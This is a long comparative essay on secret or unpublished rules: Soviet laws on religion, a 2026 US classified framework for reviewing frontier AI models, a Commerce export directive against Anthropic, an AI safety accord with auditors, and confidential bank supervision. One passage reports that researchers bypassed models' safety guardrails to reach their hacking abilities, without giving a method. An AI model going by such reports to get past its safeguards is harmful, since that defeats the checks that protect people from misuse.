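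Even the published text was hard to get. Matchett's *A Legal Textbook for Soviet Propagandists* (1976) reviews a popular handbook on the laws on religion by Georgy Golst, the compiler of the restricted lawbook. The handbook cited the basic laws on its first page but did not print them, and Matchett compared it to a detailed guide to a city's public transport without any maps. She also mentions a well-known Moscow priest who searched for the 1929 law for years before asking a Western acquaintance to find him a copy. An émigré press in New York reprinted the revised law in Russian, and smuggled copies were soon circulating secretly among believers in the Soviet Union.

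There is little evidence that publication improved the treatment of believers. Sawatsky reported in 1976 that the Reform Baptists, who rejected state control of their congregations, had half as many members in prison as in 1974 and had registered a church in Kiev. But he mentioned these changes among signs of steadier relations between the state and the churches, and those relations could have improved without a new text. Matchett welcomed that the law now described the actual situation, but she doubted that practice had changed.

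### Both sides quote the law

Soviet officials used the new law as evidence of their good faith. In *Religious Freedom in USSR*, an article for *Izvestia*, Kuroedov (1976) cited the 1975 revision as a sign that legislation on religion was still improving, and called that legislation the most humane and democratic in the world. He insisted that the state punished people only for breaking the law, never for their beliefs, and wrote that the country had more than 20,000 open places of worship.

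Four months later his deputy, Vasily Furin, gave a talk to the staff of the *Large Soviet Encyclopaedia*. *A Lecture by Furin, USSR Council for Religious Affairs*, in the Chronicle of Current Events, reports him as saying that there were really 16,000 congregations, "but in print we make the number 20,000". The aim was to stop "anti-Sovietists" from shouting that the state was stamping out religion. Believers could check Kuroedov's account of the law against the gazette, but not his figures, because only the council knew how many applications it received and refused.

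On 6 March 1976, Yakunin and the Orthodox layman Lev Regelson used the text in a 27-page letter to Philip Potter, the general secretary of the World Council of Churches. The Council was due to hear reports in August on religious freedom in the countries that had signed the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 agreement on European security and human rights. In 1965 Yakunin had accused officials of breaking Soviet law, but now he and Regelson argued that the law itself was the proof of discrimination, and quoted it at length.

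The Chronicle of Current Events' *A Letter by Lev Regelson and Gleb Yakunin* (2021) reports that the two men first discussed the need for registration, which they compared to having to ask a government office, on pain of prosecution, before inviting friends home for a celebration. They next wrote that the law let officials closing a church confiscate its holy vessels, although Orthodox canon law forbade any worldly use of the vessels and obliged believers to resist. The law also permitted preaching only during a service in a house of prayer, which in effect banned missionary work, something Christians regard as a command of Christ.

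Their last point was that schools taught atheism as a compulsory subject, while it was a crime for anyone but a parent to give a child private religious lessons.

Regelson and Yakunin also discussed a 1966 decree that made it an offence to stir up religious superstition by deceit. An official commentary gave the example of spreading rumours about the end of the world. Regelson and Yakunin replied that the whole Christian Church had been spreading this rumour for almost 2,000 years. They concluded that religious life in the country would be impossible if the authorities ever applied the laws on religion in full.

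Kuroedov's standard answer to complaints about abuses was that certain local bodies sometimes acted incorrectly and the state punished those responsible. That answer did not work against an argument based on the text of the law. Publication had thus exposed the rules to criticism, one of the two benefits Fuller expected from it. The critics still had to address their argument to the World Council of Churches in Geneva, because no Soviet court could set the law aside. In his lecture, Furin named Regelson and Shafarevich as active opponents of the state's policy on the churches.

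### The ruling of November 1990

The Soviet Union had no body that could review its laws until its last two years. The Committee for Constitutional Supervision, authorised by a constitutional amendment of 1988, began work in the spring of 1990. O. V. Brezhnev (2018), in *USSR Constitutional Oversight Committee*, explains that its powers were limited. When it found that an act violated the constitution, it could usually only suspend the act and return it to the body that had issued it. The Congress of People's Deputies, the supreme legislature, could reject the committee's findings by a two-thirds vote. But if the committee found that an act violated citizens' rights, the act lost its force at once.

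The committee used this power fairly boldly at first. In September 1990 it struck down a decree on demonstrations in central Moscow, which the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Rules Gorbachev Rally Decree Is Invalid* (1990) described as the first legal check on Gorbachev's actions. It also examined the residence permit system, under which nobody could move to a city without police permission. The rules on permits were secret, and in September the committee reported progress in getting them declassified. Declassification made the rules easier to examine but did not free people from them. In October the committee held that the system violated the constitution and human rights treaties, and ordered the government to phase it out.

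On 29 November 1990 the committee ruled on unpublished acts in general. According to Peter Maggs, an American scholar of Soviet law, it held that issuing secret legislation on citizens' rights violated the constitution and international human rights agreements. Any such legislation that state bodies did not publish within three months would become invalid.

This was a lapse rule, meaning that an unpublished act loses its force if nobody publishes it by a set date. It had a great advantage over judging secret acts one at a time, because nobody outside the government had to find them. To challenge a single secret act, a citizen or a court has to know that it exists and preferably what it contains. Under the lapse rule, an agency that kept quiet would lose its rule automatically.

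On 15 February 1991, two weeks before the deadline, the committee narrowed the ruling so that unpublished acts would lapse only if they limited citizens' rights. Acts that expanded those rights would remain valid. The exception was reasonable, since a parish relying on the property rights in Karpov's 1945 letter, for example, should not have lost them because the government had failed to publish the letter.

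The exception also made the rule harder to apply, because someone now had to read each secret act and decide which kind it was, and many would have been both. Under the narrowed rule, the 1961 instruction's bar on whole denominations would have lapsed. Its ban on insulting the clergy would have stayed in force, but no priest could have quoted it.

Maggs found that the ruling led to the publication of only a few long-secret acts during 1991. That is a small number given how many Soviet decrees had gone unpublished, although many of those had nothing to do with citizens' rights. Agencies may have let hundreds of old restrictions lapse because they no longer cared about them, so the ruling did not necessarily fail. But officials may also have kept applying those restrictions. Nobody outside the government could tell, because the committee had not made the agencies publish a list of the restrictions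 they were giving up.

The committee was also poorly placed to check whether officials were still using lapsed rules, because citizens who suspected this could not apply to it directly. Maggs thinks it was a mistake to have the committee rule on laws in the abstract, when courts could have ruled on them in real disputes. He also criticises its chairman, Sergei Alekseev, for commenting on pending cases at press conferences, and the committee as a whole for appearing to side with the Communist Party, the army and the KGB against the republics. By July 1991 it had so little authority that Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, refused when it asked him to suspend an edict.

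Alekseev was even harsher. After the failed coup of August 1991 he proposed abolishing the committee, which he described on television as "a somewhat watered-down constitutional court, without any powers". He made an exception for its decisions on human rights, and the first achievement he listed was the judgment against secret acts. He added that the authorities had largely hushed up the committee's work, so news of that judgment probably never reached many of the people it protected. The committee dissolved itself on 23 December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up.

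### What a new law changed for believers

By the time of the ruling, believers had already won most of what they had asked for. The Soviet parliament passed a law on freedom of conscience in October 1990, and *Pravda* printed it on 9 October. Codevilla's *Commentary on the New Soviet Law on Freedom of Conscience* gives the text. The law's first article guaranteed citizens the right to choose and express their attitude to religion, and the right to "the unhindered confession of a religion".

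The practical changes were to registration. Believers could now form a religious society without telling the state. To give it legal personality, ten adults could apply to register its charter, and they could go to court if officials refused. The state kept an office for religious affairs, but only to give information and advice. Later that month the Russian republic passed a similar law and repealed the 1929 law.

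This answered the complaint that Regelson and Yakunin had made in 1976. Publication in 1975 had shown believers that their congregations needed the council's permission to exist, but the requirement lasted another fifteen years. The published text gave critics better arguments, but congregations depended on the council's goodwill until the law removed the need for permission and let a court review refusals.

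### Article 15(3) and its exceptions

Russia's lawyers wanted to make the ban on secret rules permanent. On 24 November 1990, five days before the committee's ruling, a Moscow newspaper printed a draft constitution for the Russian republic, available in English as JPRS's *Draft Constitution of the Russian Federation* (1990). Under the draft, legal acts that the state had not officially published would not bind citizens, and the courts would not enforce them. Another article went further and denied any force to subordinate acts that restricted citizens' legal rights, even if the state had published them. That article would have invalidated the 1961 instruction.

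Russia's constitution of December 1993 keeps the main idea in Article 15(3). The state must publish its laws, and nobody may apply an unpublished one. The same goes for any other general rule that affects the rights, freedoms or duties of the individual. The article protects people better than the 1990 ruling in one important respect, because a person can rely on it in an ordinary court when an official invokes a secret rule against him. He must still find out that the rule exists.

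The government soon wrote down exceptions. Presidential Decree No. 763 of May 1996 requires federal agencies to register rules that affect citizens' rights with the Ministry of Justice and to publish them. Unregistered or unpublished rules have no legal effect. But the decree exempts rules, or parts of rules, that contain state secrets or confidential information. This gives agencies a reason to classify rules they would rather not publish.

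The exception covers some important decisions. In September 2022 President Vladimir Putin ordered a partial mobilisation for the war in Ukraine. The Kremlin published the decree without its seventh point, which was marked "for official use", as the lawbook of 1971 had been. A spokesman said that the missing point gave the number of reservists to be called up. The men who might have to fight therefore could not check that number.

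Published rules can also produce the same result as secret ones. Jehovah's Witnesses were on the 1961 list of denominations that officials had to refuse. In April 2017 Russia's Supreme Court banned their national organisation as extremist, after public hearings and under a published statute. The Witnesses knew which law the government was using against them, and their lawyers contested it in court and appealed, but they lost. Five years later the European Court of Human Rights held that the statute defined extremism so broadly that it could cover entirely peaceful worship.

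## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier models

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, and anyone can read it in the Federal Register. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to produce a classified way of testing how capable AI models are at hacking, and a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models early. Officials finished the framework on time but declined to publish it.

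The administration had resisted most AI rules before this order. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes the change to new models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find serious software flaws and exploit them without human help. If a bank's security staff get such a model a few weeks before criminals do, they have time to repair their systems. The order therefore provides for early access to models, first for the government and then for selected "trusted partners" such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

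Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, added that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, with broad input, to promote accountability and public trust. By the end of July, OpenAI was one of three companies commenting privately on the draft.

### Section 3 step by step

The order gives the work to the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, and Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

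They first had to build a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the order does not define the term. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's note, contrasts the secret test with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying models are public.

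The EU sets its threshold by the amount of computing used to train a model, 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so a company can work out before training whether it will cross it. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, concedes that computing power is only a rough screen for risk. A developer can arrange its training to stay under the threshold, and later fine-tuning can add abilities at little cost. A test of what a model can do should track the danger better, but a company would find the result harder to predict, even if the NSA published the test.

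Under the order, the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model meets it, or both. An article from the Federation of American Scientists interprets it as both and objects to giving the same official both roles. The Soviet Council for Religious Affairs also interpreted the rules it applied, but its decisions could close a church, whereas a designation by the NSA director does not by itself oblige a developer to do anything.

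The framework is supposed to let developers ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose the trusted partners. The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, though news reports have often described them as the 30 days before public release. The partners may then have the model for some time before the public does. The order does not explain what happens if officials are still worried on the thirtieth day. De Mooy argues that the developer should then be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it.

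Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but that statement covers only Section 3. The order's general provisions leave every agency's existing legal powers intact and rule out any right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that officials treated unfairly in a review could not sue them for breaking the order.

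### What is classified and what officials merely withhold

The order classifies the benchmarking process. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is classified too. The order does not classify the framework, and many observers expected to read it. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete, but that officials were not necessarily "going to broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. The next day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said there was no plan to release it. Only participating companies would get the details.

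Outsiders can read neither the test nor the framework, for different reasons. The test is classified, so officials cannot release it without a decision to declassify it. The order allowed them to publish the framework as soon as they finished it but did not require them to, and CBS News reported on 10 September that they still had not.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source (the developer does not offer the model for download), have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition.

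If that is right, US officials have almost as much discretion as the words "and others" gave Soviet officials in the list of barred denominations. "National security risk" is also broader than the cyber capabilities named in the order. The framework may narrow the term in a way the source did not mention, but outsiders cannot check because the framework is unpublished.

Nolan also reports that developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, not early in training, and that officials from several agencies conduct the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's own employees can make only limited use of it. This limit on internal use could be one of the more important provisions, because companies often use a model internally for some time before releasing it, and many earlier proposals for AI rules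 overlooked that period.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to have won at least one change to the draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that the three companies sent joint comments on it. They asked to keep running A/B tests, in which a developer compares two versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. The request may have been reasonable, but smaller competitors and outside researchers had no chance to comment on it.

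### Who was briefed

On 4 August officials went through the framework with industry staff. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Nolan adds Google. The White House official had told Axios that the White House was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft.

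Other accounts suggest a narrower group. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The accounts are compatible if officials included only a few small firms.

Nolan's sources believe the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The published order contains no such exclusion, so a company that reads only the order would not learn of it. The exclusion could help developers of these models, who would avoid a review, or hurt them, if cautious customers come to prefer closed models that the government has examined. Some of these developers do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The exclusion is odd given the government's worries about China, since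 the Chinese models closest to the American frontier are open-weight.

Allied governments were also uninformed about the framework. Axios asked the European Union and the United Kingdom about it, including whether foreign governments might count as trusted partners. The EU declined to comment, and the UK did not reply.

Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. With those reports, outsiders could at least have inferred what the government was looking for from some of its findings.

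### How a voluntary framework can still bind

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but did not use Section 3 to do so. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get an export licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

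A warning from a US company seems to have prompted this. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the company told senior officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safety guardrails and gained access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic said that the government had not given it specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic regarded the weaknesses it knew of as minor and common to other models.

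The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often uses private "is-informed" letters to tell a company that it needs a licence. Most have concerned sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and broader public restrictions have often followed. This letter was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

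The letter also departed from the department's published guidance. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau said that remote access to software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies relied widely on these opinions and that all three were still on the bureau's website. The letter nevertheless treated remote access to a model as something Commerce could control. A lawyer who checked the website on 11 June would have advised Anthropic that it could serve a Canadian customer without a licence, but that advice no longer held the next day.

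This resembles what happened in Kostroma in 1961, when officials cited an old published decree to believers while applying a new unpublished instruction. But the American government told Anthropic at once what it had to do, and the company announced the restriction the same day, which believers in Kostroma could not have done. Anthropic still seems not to have known what it had to fix, or why the government had not sent the same letter to its competitors.

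On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert records that Commerce ended the whole directive on 30 June. Also on 26 June, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework. Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but the dates fit OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

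So when officials wrote the framework in July, the developers knew that Commerce could take a model off the market within hours, with a private letter, on legal grounds that no court had tested. Section 3's promise of no licensing was still accurate, because Commerce had used export law instead. De Mooy thinks the labs probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the Anthropic episode affects companies' willingness to comply.

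It is hard to say how much of the companies' cooperation comes from fear. They had welcomed the order before the letter arrived, and a developer can tell customers that it has been through a government review. No developer has publicly refused a review since August, so there is no public case showing what happens to one that does. Still, a company deciding whether to volunteer would be foolish to ignore what happened in June. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic held that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

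### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On 1 September it sued the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, along with the Commerce and Treasury departments, and asked for a preliminary injunction. The complaint, filed in federal court in Washington, describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

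Allen (2026) gives the group's reasons in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Allen argues that White House and agency officials now decide whose models reach the market and who may use them, while neither Congress nor the public oversees those decisions. Allen adds that the administration has a record of playing companies off against each other and has already retaliated against AI companies for limiting how their technology is used. On this argument, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying the framework evenly, and this government has not earned enough trust for people to assume that they are.

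On 15 September the two sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, records of the legal authority, and the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents despite that month's agreement.

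The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which Protect Democracy posted on its website. An accompanying index describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises both. The government found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page.

| Records withheld | Dates (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
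|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice.

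The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's statement to Axios in August that the framework was unclassified. Somebody may have classified it afterwards, or it may have contained classified passages all along and the official was being imprecise. The fifth exemption also seems ill-suited to a finished text that officials had gone through with a roomful of companies, though they may have meant it to cover only parts of the text.

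The government also said it could not separate out and release any part of the records. That claim seems too broad for the framework, because the published order already outlines it. It is hard to see how a heading on confidentiality requirements, for example, could cause the "grave damage to national security" that the letter warns of.

The index lists messages about trusted partners from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing customers for early access before they had written the rules for it. The government pointed only to the draft order of 24 May for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. That draft records discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's legal advisers. The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

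Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. If the judge orders the government to release the seven pages, readers will learn whether the framework defines its terms and whether it leaves out open-weight models. They won't learn the threshold, because it is part of the classified test.

### The government's reasons and the critics' objections

The government has given its fullest explanation in the lawsuit. It argues that disclosure would damage national security and that the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists, which the labs handed over for national security purposes. Its case is probably strongest for withholding the names, because a list of the organisations that hold an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities would be useful to anyone hoping to steal it. The same reasoning does not apply to the criteria for choosing the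 partners. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at about 100 and notes that the government has not published those criteria either. A small security firm left off the list cannot tell whether it failed a requirement or was never considered.

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that a rulebook meant to stop companies endangering the public does not work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found the decision "baffling" and objected that the rules were both secret and voluntary.

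In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest labs and leaves everyone else uninformed. A lab that knows how ready a model must be for submission can plan its launch around the review, while a newcomer has to guess.

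The order lets any developer ask the government whether its model is covered. This is a real safeguard, and a startup worried about its model should probably use it. But the startup would not know how officials decide, so if it disliked the answer, it could not point to a passage they had misread.

Publishing the framework would not resolve all the objections to it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to give the job to a civilian agency, thinks oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The AI Now Institute has highlighted a complaint that the framework, judging from leaks, does not address many of the main concerns about AI safety. Publication would give both critics better evidence, but the NSA would still make the decisions and any gaps would remain.

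De Mooy's comparison with export controls is the most practical of the proposals. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels at which its controls applied, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether a rule affected them, and foreign spies did not learn how the government tested products. This would be harder for AI, because hacking ability has no convenient unit of measurement like key length, but officials could at least name the kinds of ability that trigger a review.

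### The accord and its auditors

The administration has published its other main agreement with the labs, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI) signed it on 29 September, and Trump posted the text on Truth Social that evening. It is two pages long, including one page for signatures.

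*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company has controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

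Some experts objected to the accord's vague language, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promise "robust internal controls", but the accord doesn't explain how robust they must be. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had promised to. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

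The administration took a firmer tone in October. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). After what happened in June, a lab would have good reason to take that warning seriously, whether or not compliance was voluntary.

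On 3 December the task force met the six companies and the White House published deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have set minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

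The public should therefore see the timetables by the end of the year. The companies also have to put the standards "in place", but the announced commitments don't require anyone to publish the standards or the auditors' reports to the board committee.

An auditor needs a standard to check a company against. If a company's standard requires it to investigate every case where a model breaks into an outside system, the auditor can confirm that it investigated all four cases last year. A reader who sees only that the company passed will not know whether the standard also required it to stop using the model. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they may adopt a common text, which they could publish.

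### Who has read the rules

Only officials, not believers, could read the Soviet instructions. In the American case, the leading regulated companies know the rules. Three commented on the draft framework, and others went through the finished version with White House staff. It has been kept from the public, most smaller developers, the customers who build their businesses on these models, and apparently much of Congress.

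This answers Fuller's argument from fair warning for the big labs, which are unlikely to break the framework out of ignorance. His other argument, that publication lets people check whether officials follow their own rules, is a bigger problem. A lab might notice if officials kept its model for 45 days when the framework allowed 30. But it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model, so it might not complain. It also may not mind much if they treat a smaller rival worse.

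Believers who complained to Moscow had good reason to object but could not quote the instructions. The labs can read the text but have little reason to object to it, which may be why the legal challenge to the June directive that Mayer Brown describes came from one of Anthropic's customers. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada that had been using Fable 5, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers.

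## Confidential supervision: banks, the EU AI Act and China's model tests

American bank regulators have long given much of their direction in private. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many banks chartered by the states. Both publish their rules, but they tell each bank privately how it is doing and what it should change.

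A supervisory expectation is something a regulator tells a firm it supervises to do, without issuing a formal rule or order. Some expectations appear in public guidance, but the ones that matter most to a particular bank usually come in a letter that the bank is not allowed to show to outsiders.

### From an examiner's finding to a private letter

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide which small businesses get loans, and an OCC examiner discovers that nobody outside the team that built the model has tested it. If the examiner thinks this is serious enough, the OCC sends the bank a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written finding that describes a problem the bank is expected to correct. The finding goes to the board, management replies with a plan and a deadline, and examiners later check the work. If the bank does too little, the OCC can begin a formal enforcement action,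 such as an order to stop an unsafe practice.

Final orders are generally public, but MRAs are not. Banks have a strong incentive to fix problems before they lead to orders, so outsiders see little of how examiners apply the rules day to day. The American Action Forum, a think tank, describes MRAs as informal communications that "often operate as de facto mandates".

The law also bars a bank from disclosing examination reports and supervisory letters without the agency's prior approval, with certain exceptions, according to the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026). Regulators call these documents "confidential supervisory information," and under the current rules anyone who discloses them without permission apparently could face criminal penalties. A second bank that uses the same lending model therefore cannot learn from the first bank's letter, and a rejected borrower cannot find out that an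 examiner had doubts about the model.

The OCC's reason for this secrecy is that banks would be less candid with examiners if their exchanges became public. Publication could also cause a run, because depositors who read that examiners were worried about a bank might withdraw their money, which could ruin a bank that still had time to recover.

Secrecy does not always prevent a bank run, though. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Its depositors did not know about these findings, but they still ran after the bank announced losses. The public learned how many findings there were only because the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision the following month.

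### What banks can learn about using AI

A bank that wants to know what examiners expect of an AI model can start with published guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC first issued jointly in 2011. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand a model and are independent enough to object to it. It also called for banks to test models before using them and monitor them afterwards.

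This kind of guidance is not law. Under a rule the banking agencies adopted in 2021, examiners may not criticise a bank simply for departing from guidance. But they may criticise a practice as imprudent, and the guidance describes what regulators consider prudent, so a bank that ignores it risks criticism.

The general principles are fairly easy to apply to a model that predicts whether a borrower will default, since the bank can compare predictions with what happened. It is harder to say how much testing is enough for a language model that drafts replies to customers' complaints. An examiner may tell a bank that 200 sample replies were too few. The bank's competitors will not see that answer, and an examiner at another bank may accept 50.

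### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Some banks objected to this way of making rules. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed limits on what examiners could require, and received 36 comments. One commenter complained that the wide use of MRAs had moved decisions "from public rulemaking to private supervision", one bank at a time. The agencies replied that they generally agreed with the proposal's supporters that reform was needed (Federal Register, 2026).

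They adopted the final rule on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out the new test. Examiners may issue an MRA if a bank has actually broken a banking or banking-related law. Otherwise, they may issue one only if a practice is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and has caused, or can reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm to the bank. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts as harm. Examiners must give the bank the basis for their finding.

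Examiners may offer a "supervisory observation" for lesser weaknesses. The bank decides whether to act on it and does not have to take it to the board.

The examiner who found the untested lending model would now have to connect the lack of testing to the bank's finances. That might be easy if the model decided half the bank's loans, but if it decided one in a hundred, the examiner could probably only make an observation. If the model was turning down applicants because of their race, the examiner could probably cite a violation of fair lending law without showing financial harm. But someone would have to find the discrimination first, and better testing is one way to find it.

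Opponents of the rule raised this problem more generally, arguing that weak policies and poor documentation can be early signs of financial trouble, and that the 2008 crisis had shown how far written rules could lag behind banks' products. The agencies answered that their experience did not support the first claim, and that examiners could still raise such weaknesses as observations. They also cited the bank failures of March 2023 as a reason to concentrate on financial risk. That answer is less reassuring for AI than for ordinary lending, because regulators have much less experience of what goes wrong with new AI systems.

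The OCC also published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency for Supervisory and Enforcement* (2026). The Soviet councils never willingly published their internal instructions. A bank can now compare an examiner's letter with the agency's instructions to examiners. The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies, did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

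The OCC published the manual and narrowed the rule together, but it could have published its old manual and left examiners' powers as broad as before. If banks receive fewer MRAs next year, the narrower test will probably be the main reason.

### Who may see the letters

The individual letters are still confidential, but more people may soon be able to read them. The FDIC proposed looser disclosure rules at the end of June 2026, and the OCC followed on 3 August. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) reports that banks could generally share the material with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time. Under the OCC's proposal, service providers would have to be based in the United States and sign a confidentiality agreement, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul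 rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026).

A company that sells an AI model to a bank is a service provider. Under the proposal, the bank could share examiners' criticisms of the model with the company, which could then correct the fault for its other customers too. At present, the bank may need the regulator's permission to do this.

The OCC's proposal would also let banks compare their treatment. A bank could give anonymised findings to a trade association or nonprofit, which could publish them in aggregate. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* adds that the organisation would first have to sign a confidentiality agreement and a separate agreement with a time limit. If enough banks took part, a trade association could show that examiners in one region demanded far more testing than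 those in another. But it would also have good reason to publicise the cases in which examiners seemed too strict and leave out the others.

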